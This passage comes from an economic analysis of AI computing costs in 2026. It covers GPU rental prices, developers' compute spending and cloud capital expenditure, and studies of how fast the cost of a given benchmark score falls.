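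SemiAnalysis' other index, a composite of contract surveys and hourly prices from clouds and marketplaces, barely moved, from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March. Providers who rent chips on demand, without a contract, usually post a fixed price and change it only occasionally. When demand rises, they run out of chips before they raise the price. The same price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026, so customers could no longer rent them at the posted price.

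Demand came from AI agents, image and video generators, and companies running open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run them on rented hardware. By March, SemiAnalysis found it almost impossible to rent H100s, H200s or Blackwell B200s for any length of time. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some tenants divided up their clusters and sublet them.

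Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of server memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost to protect their margins. Some cloud operators then delayed or abandoned new data centers because the expected returns had shrunk, which held back supply as demand was growing.

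Memory is also a large part of the cost of the AI chip itself, with outside estimates attributing roughly half the cost of manufacturing a Blackwell chip to the stacks of fast memory beside the processor. If manufacturing is a quarter of the selling price, this memory is about an eighth of it. Doubling the memory's price would then make the chip about 12 percent more expensive, provided Nvidia passed on only the extra dollars. The increases that SemiAnalysis describes affected memory elsewhere in the server, which Epoch AI's series excludes because it prices only the chip or its module. Price-performance therefore improved less for a company buying complete servers in 2026 than chip prices alone would suggest.

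An old chip can gain value even after a better one goes on sale, if the better one is in short supply. Suppose an old chip does one unit of work an hour, and a new one does four and costs its owner $4 an hour, including power and the purchase price spread over its life. If anyone can get the new chip, competition pushes its rent down to about $4 an hour, or $1 per unit of work, so nobody will pay more than $1 an hour for the old chip. But if the new chip is sold out for months, customers bid for whatever is available. If the price of a unit of work rises to $2.50, the old chip rents for $2.50 an hour and the new one for $10, although the new one still costs its owner only $4.

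The performance per dollar of buying chips can thus improve even while rents rise, and the owners of scarce new chips keep the difference. The appropriate deflator rose in early 2026 for a company that rents by the hour, but may well have fallen for one that had secured an allocation of new chips.

Old chips are also less obsolete than comparisons with the newest ones suggest. In a later article, SemiAnalysis reports that on the most advanced workloads, Blackwell chips can generate 30 times as many tokens per second as the H100's generation did a year earlier, partly because software improved over that year. But in November 2026 a Blackwell chip rented for only three to four times as much as an H100. Customers would not pay a third of a Blackwell's rent for an H100 if the 30-fold advantage held for every job. H100s can still be the cheapest option for some training work, and some customers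 have renewed their contracts at the rate they agreed to two or three years earlier. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models also keep older chips useful for longer. The cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs, and its users can run it on whatever hardware is cheap.

### Rents at the end of 2026

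Rents kept rising after March, especially for newer chips. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026), citing Ornn's price index, reports that the B200 went from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks, and that the rise coincided with the release of new frontier models. By November 28 the B200 was at $9.52 and its successor, the B300, at $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These "implied" prices may not be comparable with Ornn's, so the B200's rent may not have doubled again.

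In the same report, the H100 rented for $2.95 and the H200, which has larger and faster memory, for $6.88. That 133 percent premium is probably exaggerated, since the H200's price had jumped 15 percent that week.

A chip's rental price on a given day depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The index gives more weight to large rentals at specialized cloud companies, and the median is based on 36 listings. Switching from the index to the median partway through a data series would create an apparent price increase of almost 30 percent.

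Contract length matters even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares data center contracts by annual revenue per megawatt. Commitments of three to six months brought in about $40 million, recent three-year contracts more than $20 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis puts about 24,000 GB300 chips in a 50-megawatt cluster, or 480 per megawatt. At that density, the short contracts come to about $9.50 per chip-hour, close to the November prices for Blackwell chips, and the five-year contracts to between $2.30 and $4.45. Customers were paying two to four times as much for a short commitment as for a five-year one, which makes sense if they expect computing to become cheaper or are unsure how much they will need.

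In late November the market for new chips showed signs of weakening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. SpaceX, which rents out computing power from its large data centers, cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and Anthropic gave some chips back, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. He adds that American curbs on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad may free up more capacity. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some startups may have committed to more computing power than they could use.

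These reports do not yet show a general fall in rental prices. In the last week of November, the price of renting a B300 fell 5.7 percent, but prices for the H100, H200 and B200 all rose. SpaceX's new price is also close to the going rate for a B300, so the cut may only have brought it into line with the market. If the surplus lasts, it should spread to older chips next, because customers who can easily get a Blackwell have less reason to bid for an H100.

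### Will better models make computing more expensive?

One forecast is that rents will rise much further, because better models will earn more from the same chips. An engineer can cost an employer $250,000 a year. If a model as good as a human software engineer could run on a single H100, the chip should rent for at least that much, or $28.50 an hour. That is almost ten times the H100's rent in late November.

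A related argument is that rents will rise if AI developers' revenue grows faster than their computing power. If a developer's revenue grows tenfold in a year while its computing power grows threefold, it earns 3.3 times as much per chip. Part of that increase could come from using a larger share of its chips to serve paying customers, but if the share is already half, it can at most double, and only if the developer gives up training and research. The developer could also widen its margin, but if it already keeps 80 percent of its inference revenue after paying for computing, it would have to keep 94 percent to account for the whole increase. If neither seems likely, developers will have more money to spend on each chip, and competition between them will bid up the rent.

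However, the engineer's salary is only an upper limit on the rent. Companies pay far less for electricity, for example, than it is worth to them, because power stations compete to supply it. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, and infers that rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. Rents could rise that much only if chips stay scarce enough to make customers bid against each other.

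A simple model separates the forces at work. Let K be the number of chips, a the number of tasks each can do per hour, and ε the price elasticity of demand for tasks. If customers will pay D × (aK)^(−1/ε) for one more task, and developers' profits and running costs are ignored, then

rent per chip-hour = D × a^(1 − 1/ε) × K^(−1/ε)

More chips always lower the rent. Better algorithms, which raise a, increase it only if the elasticity, ε, is above one. More capable models raise D because they can do work that customers value more highly, and the forecast of soaring rents depends on D growing faster than the number of chips, K. If ε is one, which is near the short-run estimates for AI models, a has no effect and D is total spending, so the rent is total spending divided by the number of chips. Since installed computing power grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, spending would have to grow 2.6-fold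 to keep the rent of a given chip from falling.

In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated the supply of and demand for AI computing power. It calculated that the world's Blackwell chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, depending on how much text the model had to keep in context. The estimate was adjusted to match 111 real test runs. This capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens customers used was growing about tenfold. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was likely, especially for agents.

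The tenfold figure is weak evidence about D, as Epoch AI partly acknowledges. It counts tokens from models of every size, including the small ones behind free search summaries, and it includes growth caused by cheaper tokens. The supply estimate may also have been too low for agents, since capacity to run them later turned out to have grown 4.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI did foresee that everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper models if computing became scarce.

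Many businesses did so, though probably more because token prices fell than because of scarcity. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose over the year while token prices fell steeply because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Use of AI surged, but spending on it slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, since a fairly cheap model can now do much of the work. This counts against the forecast for now, but it is not conclusive, because Ramp sees what businesses pay for AI and not what developers spend on chips for training and research.

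The most direct objection to the $250,000 figure is that a large supply of artificial engineers would make each one less valuable. About 30 million people work as software engineers, and the world had some 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If each of those chips did one engineer's work, the supply of engineering would grow by half. With an elasticity of one, its price would fall by a third, to about $167,000 a year, or $19 an hour. At the present growth rate, there would be ten times as many chips in about two and a half years, which would lower the price to about $42,000 a year, or $4.76 an hour.

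That is still above the current rent, so the objection weakens the forecast but doesn't overturn it. The salary assumption is weaker. Most of the world's engineers earn much less than $250,000, and with a salary of $100,000, the same calculation with ten times as many chips would give a rent of $1.90 an hour, below the current rent for an H100.

Economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, because newcomers also start companies, specialize and create work for others. Artificial engineers might do the same, which would make demand for labor more elastic than the calculation assumes and strengthen the case for the forecast. But the research covers immigration that adds a few percent to a workforce over several years, which gives firms time to expand, and not a sixfold increase within three years.

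If rents did rise that far, they would change which models people use. Suppose a weak model needs two chip-hours for a job and a strong one needs one. The strong model saves its user $2 if a chip-hour rents for $2 and $20 if it rents for $20, so its developer could charge much more for it at the higher rent. This is a version of the Alchian-Allen effect, in which adding the same cost to a cheap and an expensive product makes the expensive one relatively more attractive. Uses that earn little per chip-hour, such as generating short videos for fun, would become too expensive. The move toward cheap models in 2026 suggests the market is still far from that point.

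Predictions of lasting scarcity also have a poor record. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next decade. All five fell, as mining companies found more ore and manufacturers switched to other materials. Ehrlich would have won in some other decades, so the bet is better evidence of how industries respond to high prices than of where prices will go in any given decade.

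The supply of computing power is harder to expand than mining output, because chip factories take years to build and depend on machines from very few suppliers. A long period of high rental rates is therefore more plausible than a long period of high prices was for copper or tin. But substitution can be quick when the substitute is software, because customers can switch to a smaller model in an afternoon. Rental rates did rise in early 2026, but a tenfold increase would require spending on computing to grow faster than the supply of chips for years.

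## Spending records: company accounts, capital expenditure and training budgets

Whether rents keep rising depends partly on how fast AI companies increase their spending. Evidence on that spending improved in October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts ahead of a planned stock market listing. But reports on AI spending mix three very different amounts: the cost of training one model, a developer's total spending on computing, and the capital expenditure of the cloud companies that own most of the chips.

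### What each figure counts

Developers rarely disclose the cost of a training run, so outsiders estimate how many chip-hours it took and multiply by a price per hour. At 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, the 5 × 10^26 operations behind Grok 4 would take about 350 million chip-hours. If an H100, with its share of the servers and network, costs $40,000 and lasts four years, it depreciates by $1.14 an hour. The run would then cost $400 million in depreciation, plus perhaps $40 million for electricity. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost $700 million. Buying enough of them to finish in 100 days would cost $5.8 billion, though the buyer would still own them afterwards.

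In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4 cost $40 million in hardware wear and electricity, on hardware that had cost about $800 million to buy. For a few models, they also counted developers' pay, including stock. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of those models' total cost and electricity only 2 to 6 percent, so an estimate that omits staff can miss almost half the cost.

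Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training, counted as hardware wear and electricity, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Over five years, the lower rate gives an 80-fold increase and the higher rate 525-fold. Both rates are calculated from estimates of compute, so neither is independent evidence of how much computing developers bought.

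The cost of a final training run also leaves out experiments and failed attempts, which used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A run of 10^26 operations, the upper limit for most 2026 Claude models, would cost about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour. That is less than 2 percent of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a quarter.

A developer's compute bill covers research, training and inference. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

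Epoch AI splits Anthropic's 2025 costs of $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for research and training compute, $2.7 billion for inference (running models for customers), and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. It estimated the inference figure from press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40 percent gross margin, assigning the remaining 60 percent of revenue to inference. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published more detailed accounts when it listed its shares in January 2026. It spent $192 million on compute in the first half of 2025, almost all of it on developing future models. Inference accounted for only $9 million, or about 5 percent of compute spending, compared with about 40 percent at Anthropic.

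These bills leave out some computing that cloud companies do when they sell a developer's models to their own customers. Including it might raise OpenAI's total by about 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years, which for a cloud company means land, buildings and power equipment as well as servers and chips. FactSet (2026) expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $690 billion between them in fiscal 2026. Some of that has little to do with AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025), a forecast from December 2025, attributed about 75 percent of the five companies' spending to AI.

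Epoch AI expected the AI industry's capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for the year rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Timing probably explains some of the gap between the two forecasts, because when spending is growing fast, the annual rate late in the year is well above the year's total.

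| Spending figure | What it pays for | Recent size | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | Chip wear or rent and electricity, sometimes staff | $0.4 to $0.7 billion for Grok 4, on the assumptions above | 3.5-fold |
| Anthropic's compute bill | Research, training and inference | Nearly $10 billion a quarter | About fourfold |
| OpenAI's compute bill | Research, training and inference | About $50 billion planned for 2026 | About threefold |
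| Capital expenditure of five cloud companies | Chips, servers, buildings, power equipment, some of it not for AI | About $700 billion in 2026 | 1.7-fold |

### How much computing a fourfold budget buys

Suppose a developer spends four times as much on computing as it did a year earlier, as Anthropic has been doing. If its prices follow the hardware trend, with 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, its computing grows by a factor of

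4 × 1.49 = 5.96

If it rents by the hour and rents have risen by 40 percent, its computing grows by a factor of

4 ÷ 1.40 = 2.86

The same line in the accounts is therefore consistent with sixfold growth in computing and with less than threefold growth.

This is only an illustration. The 40 percent rise took five months and applied to one-year H100 contracts, while the 49 percent is an average over all AI chips sold. The price a company pays depends on when it signed its contracts, how long they run and whether it owns its chips. If it signed a three-year fixed-rate contract in 2024, the rise in rents affects it only when it needs more chips or has to renew. If it owns its chips, the depreciation in its accounts is based on their original purchase price, regardless of current rents.

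Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter was $10 billion, half of it for computing under short-term commitments. Such computing costs "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts, according to the company's filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In Cape Fear Advisors' data, short contracts brought in two to four times as much as five-year ones. If Anthropic paid double the long-term price for the short-term half, all its computing for the quarter would have cost $7.5 billion at long-term prices. If it paid four times the long-term price, the total would have been $6.25 billion.

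The premium matters even more for growth. Press reports put Anthropic's compute spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, which fits the $8.945 billion for the half-year in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Spending then rose by about two-thirds in the third quarter. If short-term computing cost double and Anthropic had bought none of it in the second quarter, the quantity of computing rose by only a quarter. That is an extreme case, because the company had probably bought some short-term computing before July.

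OpenAI's published figures for the electrical capacity of its data centers allow a rough check on the hardware-based calculation. Capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If each year's average is midway between its starting and ending levels, OpenAI had about 4.4 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

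OpenAI reportedly spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, but estimates for 2024 differ. Epoch AI described the 2025 figure as around three times the previous year's, which implies roughly $5 billion for 2024, but its breakdown of 2024 spending comes to about $7 billion. The cost of a unit of computing power fell by 26 percent between the two years if the lower estimate is right, and by 47 percent if the higher one is. The hardware trend implies a fall of about a third, so OpenAI's spending is roughly consistent with it. However, rents fell only until the autumn of 2025, so this result is a poor guide to 2026.

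### Other distortions in the accounts

Capital expenditure pays for future capacity. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years to build. Companies pay for land, power connections and buildings well before the site performs any computation. When spending is growing by 70 percent a year, a year's capital expenditure therefore overstates the amount spent on capacity that opened that year. Axios points out that some capital expenditure also goes to maintaining existing systems.

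Leases can make capital expenditure figures too low. Epoch AI counts cash payments for property and equipment but leaves out new finance leases, which commit a company to years of payments but involve little cash at signing. If a cloud company leases a data center instead of building one, its cash capital expenditure is lower even though it gains the same capacity.

Suppliers' profit margins also inflate capital expenditure. At Nvidia's gross margin of around 75 percent, a $30,000 chip costs about $7,500 to make. If competition cut the margin to 50 percent, the price would fall to $15,000, and the same number of chips would add half as much to capital expenditure. Capital expenditure is therefore a poor measure of the labor, materials and factory time that go into AI hardware.

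Adding up different companies' spending can count the same chip more than once. When Amazon buys a chip and rents it to Anthropic, the purchase is part of Amazon's capital expenditure and the rent is part of Anthropic's compute bill. The manufacturer also records the sale as revenue.

Large spending announcements are often commitments spread over many years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $448 billion of this falls before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. Spread over the four and a quarter years from the end of September 2026, that is $105 billion a year, or 2.6 times the present rate. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass that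 level in about eight months, and the company would soon have to commit to much more.

A loss does not measure computing costs either. Nolan correctly traces most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter to an accounting charge for the rise in value of its convertible notes, a kind of debt that investors can exchange for shares. Rubio-Licht mistakenly attributes the net loss largely to computing. The operating loss, which includes spending on computing and staff, was only $567 million, and that included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

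Estimates for companies that publish less can be far off. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 runs from 842,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a factor of two. Estimates of OpenAI's headcount have also differed by about a factor of two, with press reports giving lower numbers than market research firms, and this affects any estimate of development costs that includes staff.

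Some spending figures show what usage would cost at list prices, not what a company paid. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that "coding-agent spending" by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. Epoch AI valued the researchers' usage at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, but OpenAI pays only for the computing. If computing cost a fifth of the list price, $1 million of recorded spending would cost OpenAI $200,000. The series would also fall if OpenAI cut its list prices, even if usage stayed the same. It is best read as evidence that usage is growing very fast.

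### Early forecasts of a spending limit

Spending on AI cannot grow faster than the economy forever, because it would eventually exceed the economy's total output. People have tried to work out when growth must slow since OpenAI published *AI and Compute*. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), a guest post for AI Impacts, Ryan Carey combined OpenAI's doubling time for compute with the trend in hardware prices and found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He argued that this trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years, depending on how much the richest buyer would spend. His highest budget was about $200 billion, or 1 percent of American GDP, for a government project comparable to the Manhattan Project.

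In a 2022 report also titled *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged that the trend could last a few years at most and might already be slowing. They cited cost, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of making very large numbers of them work on one model.

All three authors were right that the trend could not last, but it ended long before the money ran out. AlphaGo Zero is thought to have cost about $10 million in 2017. If the cost of the largest run had kept growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, it would have reached $200 billion between mid-2022 and late 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $40 million in hardware wear and electricity, about one five-thousandth of that. Lohn and Musser were also right that growth had slowed by the time they wrote, but the slowdown was short.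 Training compute has since grown about fivefold a year, still far faster than chips have improved.

Ajeya Cotra made the role of spending explicit in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy about when AI might transform the economy. She split growth in the resources behind the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

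Effective compute is the number of operations needed to match a training run's result using the algorithms of a base year. Cotra assumed that developers would be willing to spend about $1 billion on one training run by 2025, and that this amount would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. She expected operations per dollar to double about every two and a half years, or grow 32 percent a year. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

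Her figure for spending in 2025 holds up well, since Grok 4 probably cost somewhat under $1 billion. Hardware has improved somewhat faster than she assumed, at 49 percent a year. The largest difference is in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to rise by 26 to 41 percent a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because theirs is based on benchmark scores, which also improve with better data and with training after the main run.

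Cotra's split also gives a rough idea of what would happen if spending stopped growing. At present rates, the three factors multiply to

3.5 × 1.49 × 6 ≈ 31

If spending stayed constant, effective compute would still grow about ninefold a year, provided algorithms kept improving at the same pace. They probably would not, because constant budgets would also slow the growth of the compute available for experiments.

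If the cost of the largest training run grows 3.5-fold a year from $700 million in mid-2025, it would not reach the limit of 1 percent of American GDP, or about $330 billion, until around the middle of 2030. The industry's total spending is likely to reach its limits earlier, because the industry already spends about 3 percent of American GDP on AI infrastructure.

### Borrowing and the share of the leading developers

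Until recently, cloud companies could pay for new data centers out of the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at the five largest was growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow 23 percent. At those rates, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moved this estimate by a quarter in either direction. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in August that capital expenditure had begun to exceed operating cash flow by the second quarter. The companies remain very profitable because they deduct a server's cost from profit gradually over its life, even though they pay for it at once. To keep increasing their spending, they now have to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

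Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If the payments stop, lenders can recover money from the equipment, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

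This support makes borrowing cheaper. The largest part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not guarantee pays 8.5 percent, partly because its holders are repaid last. The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five groups of lenders are providing about $15.2 billion, and Google is guaranteeing part of the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. The evidence for the next year or two is good, since investors lent even the $4.5 billion that was not guaranteed, and provided much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. The evidence is weaker for larger amounts. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require about $690 billion, and guaranteeing the same share would expose Broadcom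 to about $600 billion of debt. Otherwise, lenders would have to accept far more of the risk, or other companies would have to guarantee the debt.

The leading developers can also grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) and his guest Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expect this to happen sooner, because the two companies earn more from each chip than their competitors and can outbid them.

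Once they have most of the world's computing power, they can grow only as fast as the world total. With chips improving 49 percent a year, quadrupling that total each year would require spending on chips to rise 2.7-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, capital expenditure would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. The two Patels discuss much lower spending, a cumulative total of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade. If capital expenditure is $1 trillion in 2026, it needs to grow only about 35 percent a year, half its recent rate, to reach a cumulative $10 trillion by the end of 2030.

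If spending stopped growing, developers would still buy more computing power each year than the year before, because chips would keep getting cheaper. At the current rate of improvement, the amount they bought would grow 49 percent a year. A tenfold increase would take almost six years, whereas training compute has recently grown tenfold in less than a year and a half.

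## Studies of what a fixed level of performance costs

On a constant budget, AI performance improves much faster than chip performance, because newer models need less computation for the same result. Researchers measure the total gain by tracking the price of a fixed level of performance. Their estimates of how fast that price falls range from threefold to 900-fold a year.

### The cheapest model above a threshold

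The researcher picks a score on a benchmark, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the price. The slope of the line is the rate of decline. In 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In March 2023 GPT-4 answered 33 percent of them correctly, when guessing would have given 25 percent. Each of these models set a new low price for doing at least as well:

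| Date | Model | Dollars per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but the actual price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. The line is steeper because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's price, and ends at 8 cents, below Phi 4's. The price also fell unevenly, dropping 12-fold in the week Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku and barely moving in the last seven months.

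Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year. The price of reaching GPT-4o's score of 53 percent on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents in December. The rate of 900-fold a year is an extrapolation from four models released in those seven months. The slowest declines, for matching GPT-3.5 on tests of general knowledge and programming, were each measured over about a year and a half. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest declines were the most recent and might not last.

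Chance also affects the results. On a test of 198 questions, a score of 75 percent has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a model slightly below a threshold will sometimes pass it. Picking the cheapest passing model among dozens tends to select these lucky models. Developers can also train small models specifically for well-known tests, which makes the price of a test score fall faster than the price of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

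### From tokens to answers

A price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model uses. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, use many more than their predecessors. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer falls only by half.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, put a price on a correct answer instead:

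cost of pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt is correct

If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs 20 cents on average. The average cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 papers of AIME, a harder American mathematics contest.

The formula leaves out the cost of recognizing a correct answer. If checking each attempt takes a dollar of someone's time, a correct answer costs $2.20, and even a free model would lower that only to $2.00. The price of finished work can therefore fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score.

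Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Zhu (2026) explains in *The Price of Intelligence* that they considered different reasoning settings and token budgets as well as different models. On average, the cost of a given score has fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

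Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. These averages include long pauses. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

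Roodman and Bye also say that AI is getting cheaper 18 times faster than lithium batteries did. Batteries became 100 times cheaper in the 33 years from 1991 to 2024. At 13-fold a year, AI becomes 100 times cheaper in 1.8 years, about one-eighteenth of the time. But battery buyers in 2024 still wanted kilowatt-hours of storage, whereas most AI customers have moved on to more capable models, so few of them have seen their own costs fall 13-fold a year.

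### The regression behind "five to ten times"

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used far more models than Cottier and colleagues. They took token prices from web pages that the Internet Archive saved between April 2024 and November 2025 from the site of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each model they used the cheapest seller's price. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on each benchmark, which Epoch AI had recorded, to get the cost of running the whole test.

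For GPQA Diamond this produced 138 prices for 93 models, because each price change adds a new entry for the model. The other two benchmarks were a set of mock AIME papers and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software. SWE-bench Verified had only 21 prices for 19 models.

Gundlach and colleagues then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × years + error

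The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near the top, so an improvement from 75 to 90 percent counts as much as one from 50 to 75. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at a given date, and β₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes each year. On GPQA Diamond, β₂ is −1.67. Since e^1.67 is 5.3, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year.

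The main estimates exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. For example, if one model scores 60 percent for $1, a later model that scores 55 percent is excluded if it costs $2 but kept if it costs 50 cents. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Undominated models | Undominated open-weight models | All models |
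|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

A factor below one means that the cost rose, so the interval for undominated models on SWE-bench Verified runs from a 47 percent annual increase to a 32-fold annual fall. The regression has only 13 data points and cannot establish that software engineering became cheaper.

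Leaving out dominated models makes sense for a buyer who wants the cheapest model that can do a job, but it also makes the measured decline in cost steeper, because it drops expensive models that came late and keeps expensive ones that came early. The effect is largest for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond. With dominated models included, their cost fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval of 0.6 to 2.4 includes an increase. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of dominated models were aiming for other things, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the faster rates apply only to customers who care only about these test scores and their cost.

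The data also omit price increases. Most occurred when a cheap seller stopped offering an old model and only more expensive sellers remained. Customers who still needed the old model had to pay more, but these increases are not evidence that the technology got worse.

### Why the estimates differ

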